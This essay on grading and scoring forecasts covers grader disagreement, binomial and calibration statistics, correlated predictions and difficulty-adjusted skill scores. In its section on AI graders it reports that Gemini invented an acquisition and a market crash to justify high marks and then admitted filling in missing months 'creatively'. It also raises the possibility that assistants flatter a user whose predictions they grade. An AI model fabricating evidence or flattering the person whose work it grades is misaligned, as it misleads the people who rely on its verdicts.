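The two volunteer groups differed by 12 points, even though they graded almost the same statements with nearly the same instructions. Armstrong had also graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true. No outside grading came close to Kurzweil's own score of 94%, which is strong evidence against it, but these results don't establish a precise accuracy rate.

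How a grader divides up the text also changes the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives a score of one out of two. If we treat the sentence as a single prediction, it fails and scores zero out of one.

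Luu was stricter about such combinations. Kurzweil predicted that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. He also left out predictions he considered too vague to grade, such as a claim that research on reverse-engineering the brain would have begun.

Even the same verdicts can produce different totals. Armstrong later organised a second round for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and 34 volunteers gave about 3,000 verdicts on 105 statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked them to judge only accuracy, so even "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. About 12% of the verdicts were "true" and another 12% were "weakly true". When Luu averaged the verdicts for each statement, only three of the 105 statements, or 3%, rounded to "true".

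Luu calls the 12% nonsensical because volunteers could skip statements. That seems too harsh, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement. The 12% is roughly the chance that a random volunteer would call a random statement true, while the 3% is the share of statements that the group as a whole considered true. Averaging pulls mixed verdicts toward the middle of the scale, so it reduces the share of clear failures as well as clear successes. About half of all the verdicts were "false", but only 32 of the 105 statements (30%) had an average that rounded to "false".

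### One prediction, three readings

Graders can also disagree about a much more careful forecast. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". At least three people have graded it.

In June 2025 Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's prediction that computing power and better algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a threefold improvement. Delisle found that the overall pace was about right, although individual models were well above or below the trend. Jamie Harris checked a much wider range of claims in March 2026. Another grader published a scorecard a few months later, rating three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

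Delisle and Harris graded different sets of predictions, and the third grader used both of their reviews as evidence. A kappa calculated from the three gradings would be misleading, because they aren't independent and don't cover the same list.

The one "wrong" verdict concerned Aschenbrenner's prediction that open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. The third grader based this verdict on their own estimate that the leading open models were only three to six months behind the best private ones. But the verdict depends on how we read the prediction.

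| Reading | Situation in mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The very best models will be private | They were | Right |
| Open models will fade | They were a few months behind | Wrong |
| Secrecy will give the US a lasting advantage | Still disputed | Open |

The grader chose the broad reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on it. Guarding the best models like state secrets would achieve little if rivals could download something similar a few months later. That's a reasonable argument about what Aschenbrenner meant, but a reader who takes the narrow reading would find no wrong predictions on the scorecard.

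A commenter objected that the open models were much further behind than the grader implied, and that investors clearly believed in the private companies' advantage. The grader conceded that someone could judge that the claim about fading was wrong and that the claim about a lasting advantage was unresolved.

The scorecard also states in advance what would change each verdict. For open source, the verdict would return to "open" if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. This is a good habit because it stops the grader from inventing a new standard later, but it only helps with disagreements about the facts. Someone who prefers the narrow reading will disagree with the verdict whatever the size of the gap.

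### AI systems as graders

The third grader had a lot of help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with the research and drafting, but took responsibility for the verdicts. Other forecasters have gone further and asked AI systems to do the grading. An AI assistant can grade a long list in minutes and regrade it as often as anyone likes. This makes a second opinion easy to get, but the assistant may get the facts wrong.

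In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Dan Taylor-Watt asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini to mark his 16 predictions for 2025, then added his own marks. All four marked each prediction out of ten and gave an overall mark.

| Grader | Average of the 16 marks | Overall mark given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1 | 6 |
| Claude | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemini | 7.9 | 8 |
| Taylor-Watt | 6.1 | 6.8 |

Gemini gave him ten out of ten for predicting that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI startup, while ChatGPT gave the same prediction one and Claude gave it zero. Gemini cited Microsoft's $9.5 billion purchase of a company called Synapse AI, which never happened. It also supported a nine out of ten with an invented market crash. When Taylor-Watt challenged it, Gemini replied that its search results had stopped in August, so it had "creatively" filled in the rest of the year.

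Those inventions don't fully explain Gemini's high marks. Gemini was also a more generous grader. If we leave out both predictions, its average is still 7.6, compared with 6.5 for ChatGPT and 6.8 for Claude.

Kappa shows this too. If we count seven or more as a hit, Claude agrees with ChatGPT on 13 of the 16 predictions, and with Gemini on 13 as well. But kappa is 0.59 for Claude and ChatGPT and 0.48 for Claude and Gemini, because Gemini gave 14 hits and so would often have agreed with Claude by chance.

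Taylor-Watt's own marks aren't an independent check, because he had seen the others first. He gave the same mark as Claude on 12 predictions, as Gemini on six and as ChatGPT on five. His overall mark was also the same as Claude's, although it was well above the average of his own marks.

He had graded his 2024 predictions alone, so his scores for the two years aren't comparable, because any change could come from the new procedure. To compare them, he would need the same assistants to grade both lists with the same instructions and model versions, since an updated model is effectively a new grader. It would also help to hide who wrote the predictions. His prompt began by saying they were his own, which may have encouraged flattery.

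An AI grader's evidence needs checking before anyone relies on its verdicts. A person can ask it for a source for every factual claim and open each one, which would have exposed the Synapse AI deal. Comparing several assistants also helps, but they may have learned from much of the same text and share the same mistakes. Three matching verdicts from AI systems are therefore weaker evidence than three from people who reached them separately.

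## Is the change larger than chance would produce?

Luck can change a forecaster's score even when two careful graders agree on every verdict. A forecaster whose ability never changes won't get the same number right every year, just as a fair coin doesn't land heads exactly five times in every ten tosses. Before we try to explain a change in the score, we should work out how large a change luck alone would cause.

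### How far a ten-item score moves by itself

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions a year, each has a 50% chance of coming true, and none of them affects the others. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of hits and misses. Counting the sequences that contain each number of hits gives the binomial distribution:

| Hits out of 10 | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 20.5% |
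| 5 | 24.6% |
| 6 | 20.5% |
| 7 | 11.7% |
| 8–10 | 5.5% |

This forecaster scores exactly 50% in only about one year in four. She gets between three and seven right 89% of the time, so a score of 30% one year and 70% the next would not be unusual.

We can also start from the score and ask which hit rates could plausibly have produced it. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest textbook method, the Wald interval, works badly on short lists. For two hits out of ten it gives a range from −5% to 45%, and nobody can have a negative hit rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against it for general use and notes that statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval instead. For k hits out of n predictions, the Wilson interval is:

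(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

This gives a range of 6% to 51% for two hits out of ten, and 24% to 76% for five out of ten. Another method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a wider range for two out of ten, from 3% to 56%, but *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that statisticians generally consider it too cautious unless the list is long.

### Testing eight years against one rate

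We can test whether a single hit rate could explain all eight yearly lists of predictions in the State of AI Report. Across the lists, 33 of 69 predictions were full hits, or 47.8%. At that rate, a list of ten would average 4.78 hits. For each list, we square the gap between actual and expected hits, then divide by the variance that chance would produce, n × 0.478 × 0.522, where n is the number of predictions on the list.

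| List | Graded | Hits | Expected hits | Squared gap ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 3.83 | 0.34 |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 2.87 | 0.85 |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 3.83 | 0.69 |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 3.83 | 0.02 |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 4.30 | 0.22 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 4.78 | 3.10 |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 33 | 5.26 |

The total is the chi-square statistic. It has seven degrees of freedom because we estimated the rate from the same eight lists, so luck alone would produce a total of about 7 on average. The actual total is 5.26, so the yearly scores varied slightly less than we'd expect from a forecaster with a constant hit rate. The p-value, the chance of a total at least this large if the rate never changed, is about 0.63. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

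The chi-square calculation is an approximation, and a common rule of thumb is to trust it only when every expected count is at least five. Every list here has fewer than five expected hits, so a permutation test, which doesn't rely on the approximation, is safer. It repeatedly shuffles the actual verdicts and counts how often the result is at least as uneven as the real pattern.

The 2024 list had five hits out of ten, and the 2025 list had two. If we write "hit" on seven of 20 cards and "no hit" on the rest, shuffle them and deal two piles of ten, the second pile will contain two hits or fewer in about 17% of deals. So a fall at least as large as five to two would happen about one time in six even if nothing had changed between the two years. If we also count rises at least that large, the figure is 35%.

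To test the whole record:

1. Mark 33 of 69 cards as hits.
2. Shuffle them and deal piles of 8, 6, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10.
3. Calculate the chi-square total for the piles.
4. Repeat this several thousand times on a computer.
5. Count how often the total reaches 5.26 or more.

That share is the p-value. The approximation would have to be very wrong to turn 0.63 into a significant result, so here the choice of test hardly matters. It matters much more when the p-value is close to 0.05.

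The binomial distribution also assumes that every prediction had the same chance of success. If five of a forecaster's ten predictions had an 80% chance and the other five had a 20% chance, she would still average five hits, but her score would vary less than if each had a 50% chance. Her chance of two hits or fewer would be 2.2% instead of 5.5%.

### The trap of picking the worst year

A reader who had noticed only the bad 2025 score might instead test it against the earlier record. Before 2025, the State of AI Report had 31 hits out of 59, or 53%. At that rate, a list of ten would have two or fewer hits only about 4% of the time, which looks significant.

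We chose 2025 because it was the worst year, so we need the chance that any of the eight years would look this bad. If each year has a 3.9% chance, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.961⁸, or about 27%. That is slightly too high, because most of the lists had fewer than ten predictions. A list that short has only a few possible scores, and the chance of one this unlikely is generally below 3.9%. Using the real length of each list, I get about 20%.

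 The fall in 2025 is therefore much less surprising than the 4% suggests.

We also chose the measure after seeing the results. The strict hit rate fell to 20%, but the lenient hit rate was 70% in all three of the latest years, so someone who had looked at the lenient rate first would have seen no change to test.

The same caution applies to the split between hits and partials. Among predictions that earned any credit, the graders called 31 of 39 full hits before 2025 and two of seven in 2025. If we randomly reassign those 46 verdicts, 2025 gets two or fewer full hits only 1.4% of the time. We could have singled out any of eight years, and allowing for that raises the probability to roughly 10%. This is still weak evidence of a change, but it is stronger than the evidence that the overall hit rate changed.

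Comparing topics can lead to the same mistake. The State of AI Report describes geopolitics and investment as weak spots, with half-credit scores of 38% on only four graded predictions each, and industry as a strength, with 75% on ten. A chi-square test on the full hits in all nine topics gives a p-value of about 0.7, so these differences could easily be luck too.

### What ten predictions can detect

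The forecasters' hit rate may still have changed, since a large change can go undetected when a list is short. The 95% interval for the drop between the earlier lists and the 2025 list runs from roughly zero to 51 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either no decline or a very large one.

We can calculate how often we would detect a real drop. Suppose the forecaster's true hit rate used to be 53%, and we decide to flag a drop if a new list of ten forecasts has two hits or fewer.

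| True rate on the new list | Chance of raising the alarm |
|---|---|
| 53% (no change) | 4% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 16% | 79% |
| 10% | 93% |

Researchers often design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. By that standard, ten predictions are enough to detect a fall from 53% only if the forecaster's true rate drops to about 16% or lower. If it dropped to 30%, we would miss the change more often than not.

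This calculation overstates the evidence for a change because it treats the old rate as known. If we have only one list of ten predictions from each year, even a fall from five hits to one isn't significant. By the card test, a fall at least that large would have a 7% chance of occurring if the true rate hadn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 50% to 20%, we would need about 40 predictions on each list. For a fall from 50% to 40%, we would need about 390.

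### Two years of calibration

The blogger Scott Alexander publishes about a hundred predictions a year, many about politics and the economy and others about his blog, his friends and his habits. He gives each prediction a probability, so we can check his calibration as well as his hit rate. In *2020 Predictions*, he concluded that he had been overconfident at almost every level of confidence. A year later, in *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, he found himself "very slightly underconfident".

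Alexander groups his predictions into bins by stated probability. He turns every prediction below 50% into its opposite, so a 10% chance that something will happen becomes a 90% chance that it won't. The table adds a Wilson interval to each of his results.

| Stated probability | 2020: right | 95% interval | 2021: right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6–55% | 7 of 13 (54%) | 29–77% |
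| 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 28–72% | 11 of 22 (50%) | 31–69% |
| 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 50–86% | 20 of 26 (77%) | 58–89% |
| 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 43–80% | 20 of 23 (87%) | 68–95% |
| 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 62–94% | 10 of 11 (91%) | 62–98% |
| 95% or more | Too few to judge | – | 8 of 8 (100%) | 68–100% |

Every interval includes the probability he stated, though the 80% bin for 2020 only just does. In the 60% bin for 2021, he got 11 of 22 predictions correct. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 11 or fewer about 23% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of overconfidence. Some calibration charts show this chance variation with consistency bars, which *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) defines as the range that would contain 95% of the results from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For this bin, the bar would run from 9 to 17 correct predictions.

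Charts without such bars are easy to misread. *Calibrate* (2022) points out that most of them mark each bin with a single dot, however many forecasts it contains. On Alexander's chart, eight correct predictions out of eight would look as reliable as 800 out of 800.

The 50% bin can't show overconfidence, because whether a 50% prediction counts as right depends on how Alexander worded it. If he had worded all nine of his 50% predictions for 2020 the opposite way, he would have got seven right instead of two. He says his readers argue about this every year.

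Combining bins gives a more sensitive test. In 2020, his predictions from 60% to 90% should have produced 59 correct answers out of 78, and he got 53. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would be off by at least six in either direction about 13% of the time. In 2021, he should have got about 60 out of 82, and he got 61. He went from 7.7 percentage points overconfident to 1.6 points underconfident. A change at least that large would happen about 17% of the time if he had been perfectly calibrated in both years.

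So the reversal isn't good evidence that Alexander's calibration improved. He saw no consistent pattern in his 2021 errors and sensibly said he wouldn't change much because of them.

### A thousand predictions

The researcher Katja Grace has a much longer record. Over four years she entered predictions in a spreadsheet until a thousand had resolved. Many were about small things, such as whether she would see a housemate before midnight. In a set of 630 that were mostly not about her own behaviour, the average gap between the probability she gave and how often the events happened, across eleven bins, was just under three percentage points.

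That is about as good as a record of this length can look. With 630 predictions spread evenly over eleven bins, luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average gap of about four points. Some of Grace's closest matches must be partly luck. Of her 80 predictions near 70%, she expected 54.88 to come true and 55 did, but luck would typically move that number by about four in either direction.

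Her record is also long enough to show that she was broadly overconfident about her own behaviour. When she included the 370 predictions about what she would do, the average gap rose to 6.25 points, although a longer record should have made it smaller. Alexander's yearly lists mix both kinds of prediction in much smaller numbers, which makes a pattern like this hard to find.

Grace uses probabilities such as 27% and 33%, so someone has to decide where each bin begins and ends. *Calibrate* warns that small changes in the number of bins can have drastic effects on the chart, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) checks for this by plotting the same rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins. One of Grace's readers suggested that a forecaster who notices that her 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time could start adding near-certainties to that bin.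 The bin's average would then look fine, although she had been underconfident about the near-certainties and overconfident about the rest.

### When forecasts fail together

All the calculations so far assume that one prediction's success tells us nothing about another's. Alexander's 2020 list breaks that assumption. He wrote it in the spring, after the pandemic had begun, but he expected lockdown to end much sooner than it did. He gave a 90% chance that he would be back to working outside his home, 95% that his group could restart its regular Dungeons & Dragons game, and 60% that he would travel to Alaska, all of which a long lockdown would make less likely.

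Alexander traced most of his mistakes that year to two big errors. He misjudged how long lockdown would last, and he failed to foresee a dispute with the New York Times and its aftermath, which disrupted his plans for his blog. Counting each failed prediction separately would therefore overstate the number of independent errors he made.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, study the same problem in election forecasts. A forecaster who predicts the winner in every state seems to provide dozens of tests per election, but one polling error can spoil many of them at once. If each pair of predictions has the same correlation r, the variance of the forecaster's accuracy over n predictions in one election is:

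variance = σ²(1 − r)/n + σ²r

Here σ² is the variance for a single prediction. Adding predictions shrinks the first term, but the second stays the same no matter how many states the forecaster covers.

With independent predictions, the variance would be σ²/n. By asking how many independent predictions would give the same variance as the correlated ones, we get the effective number of forecasts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

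The r in this formula is the average correlation between whether one forecast succeeds and whether another does. Ten forecasts with r = 0.5 provide as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

| Average correlation | 10 forecasts are worth | 100 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Even a small correlation between outcomes matters on a long list. If Alexander's 78 predictions from 60% to 90% had an average correlation of only 0.02, they would carry about as much information as 31 independent ones, and his shortfall of six would be quite ordinary. For the State of AI Report, a correlation of 0.1 within each list would raise the chance of two or fewer hits in 2025 from 4% to about 11% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes. Allowing for our having picked the worst year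 would raise it further.

The formula also applies to several forecasters answering the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of the AI models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, three people would count as about 2.1 independent forecasters.

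We can rarely measure r from a single list, because a shared surprise happens only once. Instead, we can group predictions that depend on the same thing. Alexander's 2020 list has three predictions about US coronavirus deaths, with thresholds of 100,000, 300,000 and 3 million, and two about the price of Bitcoin. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) shows that duplicating an event gives it extra weight in a forecaster's score, and suggests that giving each group of related events equal weight may be better. The number of groups is then a rough guide to how much evidence the list contains.

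Covering many topics helps, but researchers disagree about how much. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, treats its questions as independent. The paper acknowledges that this could make it too confident about differences between models, but says the variety of its questions offers some reassurance. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) are more worried in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, arguing that an event such as the pandemic affects virtually every question about the real world.

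Paleka and colleagues also describe how a forecaster can exploit questions that depend on the same event. In September 2024, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners, while a gambler could assume one winner, answer every question accordingly, and have either an excellent year or a terrible one. Anyone who bases a whole list of predictions on a single view of the future will have similar swings, even without meaning to gamble.

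Alexander drew a different lesson from his bad year. If a few years are very strange and nobody knows in advance which ones, a forecaster who is calibrated in the long run should look slightly underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. The argument is sound, but a forecaster could use it to excuse any bad year, so it needs checking against several years. By his own figures, he was 4% underconfident in 2019, about 10% overconfident in 2020 and about 2% underconfident in 2021, which leaves him about 1% overconfident on average. Three years are too few to settle the matter, but they fit his explanation.

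For the same reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each. Annual lists do this automatically. If the correlation is 0.1 within each year and zero between years, ten yearly lists of ten predictions are equivalent to about 53 independent forecasts, while a single list of a hundred is equivalent to about nine. The advantage is smaller for a forecaster who holds the same mistaken view every January, because it affects every list.

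## Were the questions equally hard each year?

A score can also fall because the questions got harder. A forecaster who writes a new list of predictions every year chooses her own questions, and she may choose harder ones some years without meaning to.

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) give a sports example in *An IRT forecasting model*. A forecaster who gives the eventual winner of a match an 80% chance earns the same Brier score whether the teams were equal or were the best and worst in the league. Bo and colleagues expect forecasters to prefer questions that look easy or fall within their own field, which makes the forecasters seem better than they are.

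There is some evidence that people choose easier questions when they can. Forecasts about the distant future ought to be less accurate than short-range ones. They were less accurate in the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament whose organisers wrote the questions, but long-range forecasts score better on PredictionBook, a website where users write their own. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that tracks its staff's predictions, suspects that PredictionBook's users attempt a long-range question only when it looks easy.

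### The skill score

The usual correction is to score a comparator on the same questions:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / comparator's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only equals the comparator gets 0, and one who does worse than the comparator gets a negative score. The name is slightly misleading because a lucky year also raises the score.

Suppose Anna forecasts ten unlikely events in one year, and one of them happens. She gave that event and four others a 20% chance, and the remaining five a 5% chance. The comparator's forecast is 10% for every event, the past rate of such events. The next year she forecasts ten events with close to even odds, and her forecasts and the results are the same as in her earlier comparison with Ben. This time the comparator's forecast is 50% for every event, as Ben's was.

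| | Easy year | Hard year |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's Brier score | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Comparator's Brier score | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Anna's skill score | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Anna's raw score is twice as bad in the second year, but she beat the comparator by much more.

On a short list, one outcome can change the skill score a lot. If the one unlikely event in the easy year hadn't happened, Anna's Brier score would have improved to 0.021 and the comparator's to 0.010, so her skill score would have dropped from 0.10 to −1.1. *Forecast verification*, an online guide written by meteorologists, warns that the score is unstable on small samples, especially when the events are rare. It also notes that the score isn't strictly proper, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by misstating her beliefs.

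Subtracting one Brier score from the other avoids both problems. Anna would have gone from 0.009 ahead of the comparator to 0.011 behind it, which is a more sensible measure of one event's effect.

### Choosing a comparator

The simplest comparator is a forecast that nothing will change, and it is often hard to beat. Bo and colleagues studied 157 questions from the Good Judgment Project. Of these, 120 ended with the status quo intact, 32 ended in a change, and five fit neither group. Always predicting no change would have been right on 79% of the 152 questions they could classify.

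The **historical base rate** is how often similar events happened in the past. As a comparator, it works better than "no change" when changes are fairly common, but someone has to decide which events count as similar. A prediction about a chip company's value could be compared with the record of all large companies, all chip companies, or chip companies during a boom, and each would give a different rate. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports that meteorologists generally agree the comparator should be whichever simple method forecasts best. A weighted average of the base rate and "no change" does better than either alone.

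When there is no useful history, the comparator can give every possible answer the same probability. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) treats this as the minimum that a forecaster should beat.

A betting market's price or a forecasting platform's crowd estimate is a harder benchmark to beat, because it reflects much of what people knew at the time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the crowd's median at the time of the forecast. The date matters because a crowd in June has seen five months of news that a forecaster in January hadn't.

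However, many questions have no market. A forecaster can also copy the market price, which gives her a good Brier score but a skill score of zero. That is fair, because she added nothing to what the crowd already knew.

If several people answer the same question, their average score shows how hard it was. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, subtracts the average Brier score on each question from each system's score. Suppose Anna scores 0.04 on a question where the average is 0.05, and Ben scores 0.22 on one where the average is 0.30. Anna's raw score is better, but she beat the average by only 0.01, while Ben beat it by 0.08.

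*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) also divides the result by how widely the scores on that question varied. It notes that there are many ways to make this adjustment and that choosing one over another is hard to justify. All of them depend on who answered. If only the best forecasters attempt a hard question, their good average score will make it look easy.

ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question, which it estimates from all the systems' results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the benchmark subtracts this difficulty from the raw score and adds back the average difficulty, so that always forecasting 50% still scores 0.25.

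### Are the State of AI predictions long shots?

The State of AI Report says the "honest benchmark is not a coin flip". It argues that most of its predictions concern rare events, so a forecaster who predicted nothing unusual would score well.

We can test the second claim on the authors' scorecard. They expected things to stay much the same in only about five of the 69 graded predictions, such as the 2024 prediction that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position. Those five earned four hits and a partial. The other 64 would come true only if something new happened, and they earned 29 hits, 12 partials and 23 misses. A rule that always predicts no change would match the authors' predictions on only the first five.

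| How we count partials | Authors right | "No change" right |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction failed | 48% | 57% |
| Half and half | 57% | 49% |
| The prediction came true | 67% | 41% |

So predicting no change wouldn't have scored especially well, and it would have beaten the authors only under the strictest count.

The first claim is harder to test. If each of the 64 events had a 20% chance, we would expect about 13 to happen in full, and rarely more than 20. The graders counted 29. Either the authors are very good at picking which rare events will happen, or the events weren't so rare given what people knew at the time, or generous grading helped.

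Some of the predictions were not long shots. In 2018 the authors predicted that a lab in China would make a significant research breakthrough, and in 2023 that a Hollywood-grade production would use generative AI for visual effects. The 11 predictions that name a sum of money fit the authors' description better. Four of them were hits (36%), compared with 29 of the other 58 (50%). The difference is in the direction they claim but small enough to be luck.

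The paper is right that 50% is an arbitrary standard for its list. But calling the events rare doesn't establish a better one, because a comparator has to measure how rare they were. That would require an outside probability for each prediction from the day it was published.

The "no change" rule can't show whether 2025 was a harder year either, because a useful comparator has to be able to do badly in the same year as the forecaster. All ten predictions on the 2025 list needed something new to happen, so the rule was right exactly when the authors were wrong. Between the 2024 and 2025 lists, the authors fell from five hits to two, and the rule rose from six correct to eight.

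### Adjusting for the mix of subjects

The 2025 list might have been harder because it covered harder subjects. The forecasters have a poor record on geopolitics, and three of the ten 2025 predictions were about it. To check this, we calculate what the 2025 list would have earned at each subject's half-credit score from 2018 to 2024.

| Subject | Earlier score | Earlier predictions | 2025 predictions | Expected points | Actual points |
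|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 38% | 4 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Research | 63% | 16 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Media | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Industry | 75% | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Policy | 67% | 6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 67% | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 10 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

The expected score for this mix of subjects is 58%, just below the 59% that the authors earned on all their earlier lists. They scored 45%, so the mix explains only about one point of the fourteen-point fall. They did better than usual on geopolitics, and the shortfall came mostly from media and industry.

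These rates are based on very few predictions. The media rate comes from three, including the one about the song that reached number 27 in Germany, which the graders called a hit. If we count that doubtful hit as a miss, the media rate drops to 33% and the expected score for 2025 drops to 51%, so this one verdict can account for half of the gap.

Larger groups make the estimate steadier. If we put policy, geopolitics and investment in one group, its earlier score is 50% on 14 predictions, and everything else scores 62% on 45. The expected score for 2025 is then 57%, almost the same as before. The remaining shortfall is about 1.2 points out of ten, and luck alone typically moves the score on ten predictions by about 1.4 points.

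A prediction's subject is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. One prediction on the 2025 list was that a real-time generative video game would become the year's most-watched title on Twitch, a streaming site. That is far bolder than predicting AI effects in a Hollywood production, but both count as media.

The form of a prediction also matters, though it may not fully explain 2025's many partials. Five of the ten predictions for 2025 joined two developments, such as an executive order and a Supreme Court ruling against it, and four of those five ended as partials. By a loose count, the 2024 list also had about five such predictions, but the whole list produced only two partials.

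### Sixteen out of seventeen

A forecaster can also keep her score high by predicting safe things every year. Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 and marked 17 as "high confidence". The first of these was that AGI wouldn't arrive that year. In nine of the others, he predicted that something would "continue", including copyright lawsuits, hallucinations and weak regulation in the US. At the end of the year, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct, or 94%.

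Marcus didn't attach probabilities, so we have to make some up to score his record. Suppose "high confidence" means 90%, which gives him an excellent Brier score of 0.057. Suppose also that 12 of the predictions were near-certain, and that the one he got wrong was among the other five. Without those 12, his hit rate falls to 80% and his Brier score worsens to 0.17.

Estimating the chance a crowd would have given each prediction is better than removing the near-certain ones, because nobody has to decide where "near-certain" begins. If a crowd would have given each of the 12 safe predictions a 97% chance, Marcus's skill score depends on the chances the crowd would have given the other five.

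| Crowd's probability for each of the five | Crowd's Brier score | Marcus's Brier score | Marcus's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.051 | 0.057 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.121 | 0.057 | 0.53 |

The same 16 out of 17 could be slightly worse than the crowd or far better than it.

Some of his predictions went against what other people were saying. He named Elon Musk as someone who expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded six predictions that people made during 2025 about that same year, and this one was the only one she marked correct.

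That is a point in his favour, but beating those six people is easier than beating a market price. They aren't a fair sample of the crowd because, as Taylor notes, people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect rapid progress.

Repeated safe predictions provide less evidence than the hit rate suggests. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, someone who predicted every January that it wouldn't arrive that year would have about a 60% chance of a perfect record after ten years. If the yearly chance were 1%, that would rise to about 90%. Ten hits in a row therefore do little to show whether the yearly chance is closer to 5% or 1%. The year AGI arrived would also count as only one miss, even though it is the year that matters most.

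For 2026, Marcus again predicted no AGI, which he called a holdover that would no longer surprise many people. Most of his other predictions were about change, such as a growing backlash against generative AI. He also predicted that he would be less accurate than in 2025 because the field had become more open to new ideas. If his score falls, the shorter and riskier list could be enough to explain it. The fairest comparison would score repeated predictions separately from new ones in both years.

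### Calibration on home-made questions

Stating probabilities doesn't solve the problem if the forecaster still writes the questions. Discussing Scott Alexander's yearly lists, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who used to bet on prediction markets for a living, argues that no number can measure how well people are doing on questions they wrote themselves, because they can always write easier ones. He recommends examining the reasoning behind each forecast instead. He thinks calibration is still worth checking but is only a small part of forecasting well.

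In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Alexander agreed with most of Mowshowitz's criticisms of his forecasts, but he couldn't tell whether the criticisms were right or whether hindsight had influenced both men. He also said that forecasts are most valuable to him where no market exists, as when he is deciding whether he would be happier in another job. Calibration is one of the few ways to check such forecasts.

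Mowshowitz's habit is a good answer to the first objection. When Alexander publishes a list, Mowshowitz writes down, before anyone knows the outcomes, which probabilities he would raise or lower. His judgments provide a comparison that can't benefit from hindsight, although they aren't fully independent because he sees Alexander's numbers first.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a comparator, even when it covers hundreds of predictions. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and scored 743 of them, with a Brier score of 0.217. About half of the predicted events happened, so always forecasting 50% is a reasonable base-rate comparator, and the skill score against it is 0.13.

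The organisation cites two scores for comparison, 0.21 for untrained first-year forecasters in the Good Judgment Project and 0.150 for the Metaculus community. Its staff look worse than both, but it rightly warns against reading much into the comparison. The questions were very different, and forecasters on those platforms could update their answers as news came in, while its own staff forecast once, often in seconds or minutes.

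The staff also chose their own questions and usually graded the answers. Another 602 predictions were ready for grading but hadn't been graded yet, and they may not resemble the 743 that had. A better test would be to ask a colleague who didn't work on the grants to assign probabilities to a random sample of the questions before the outcomes are known.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

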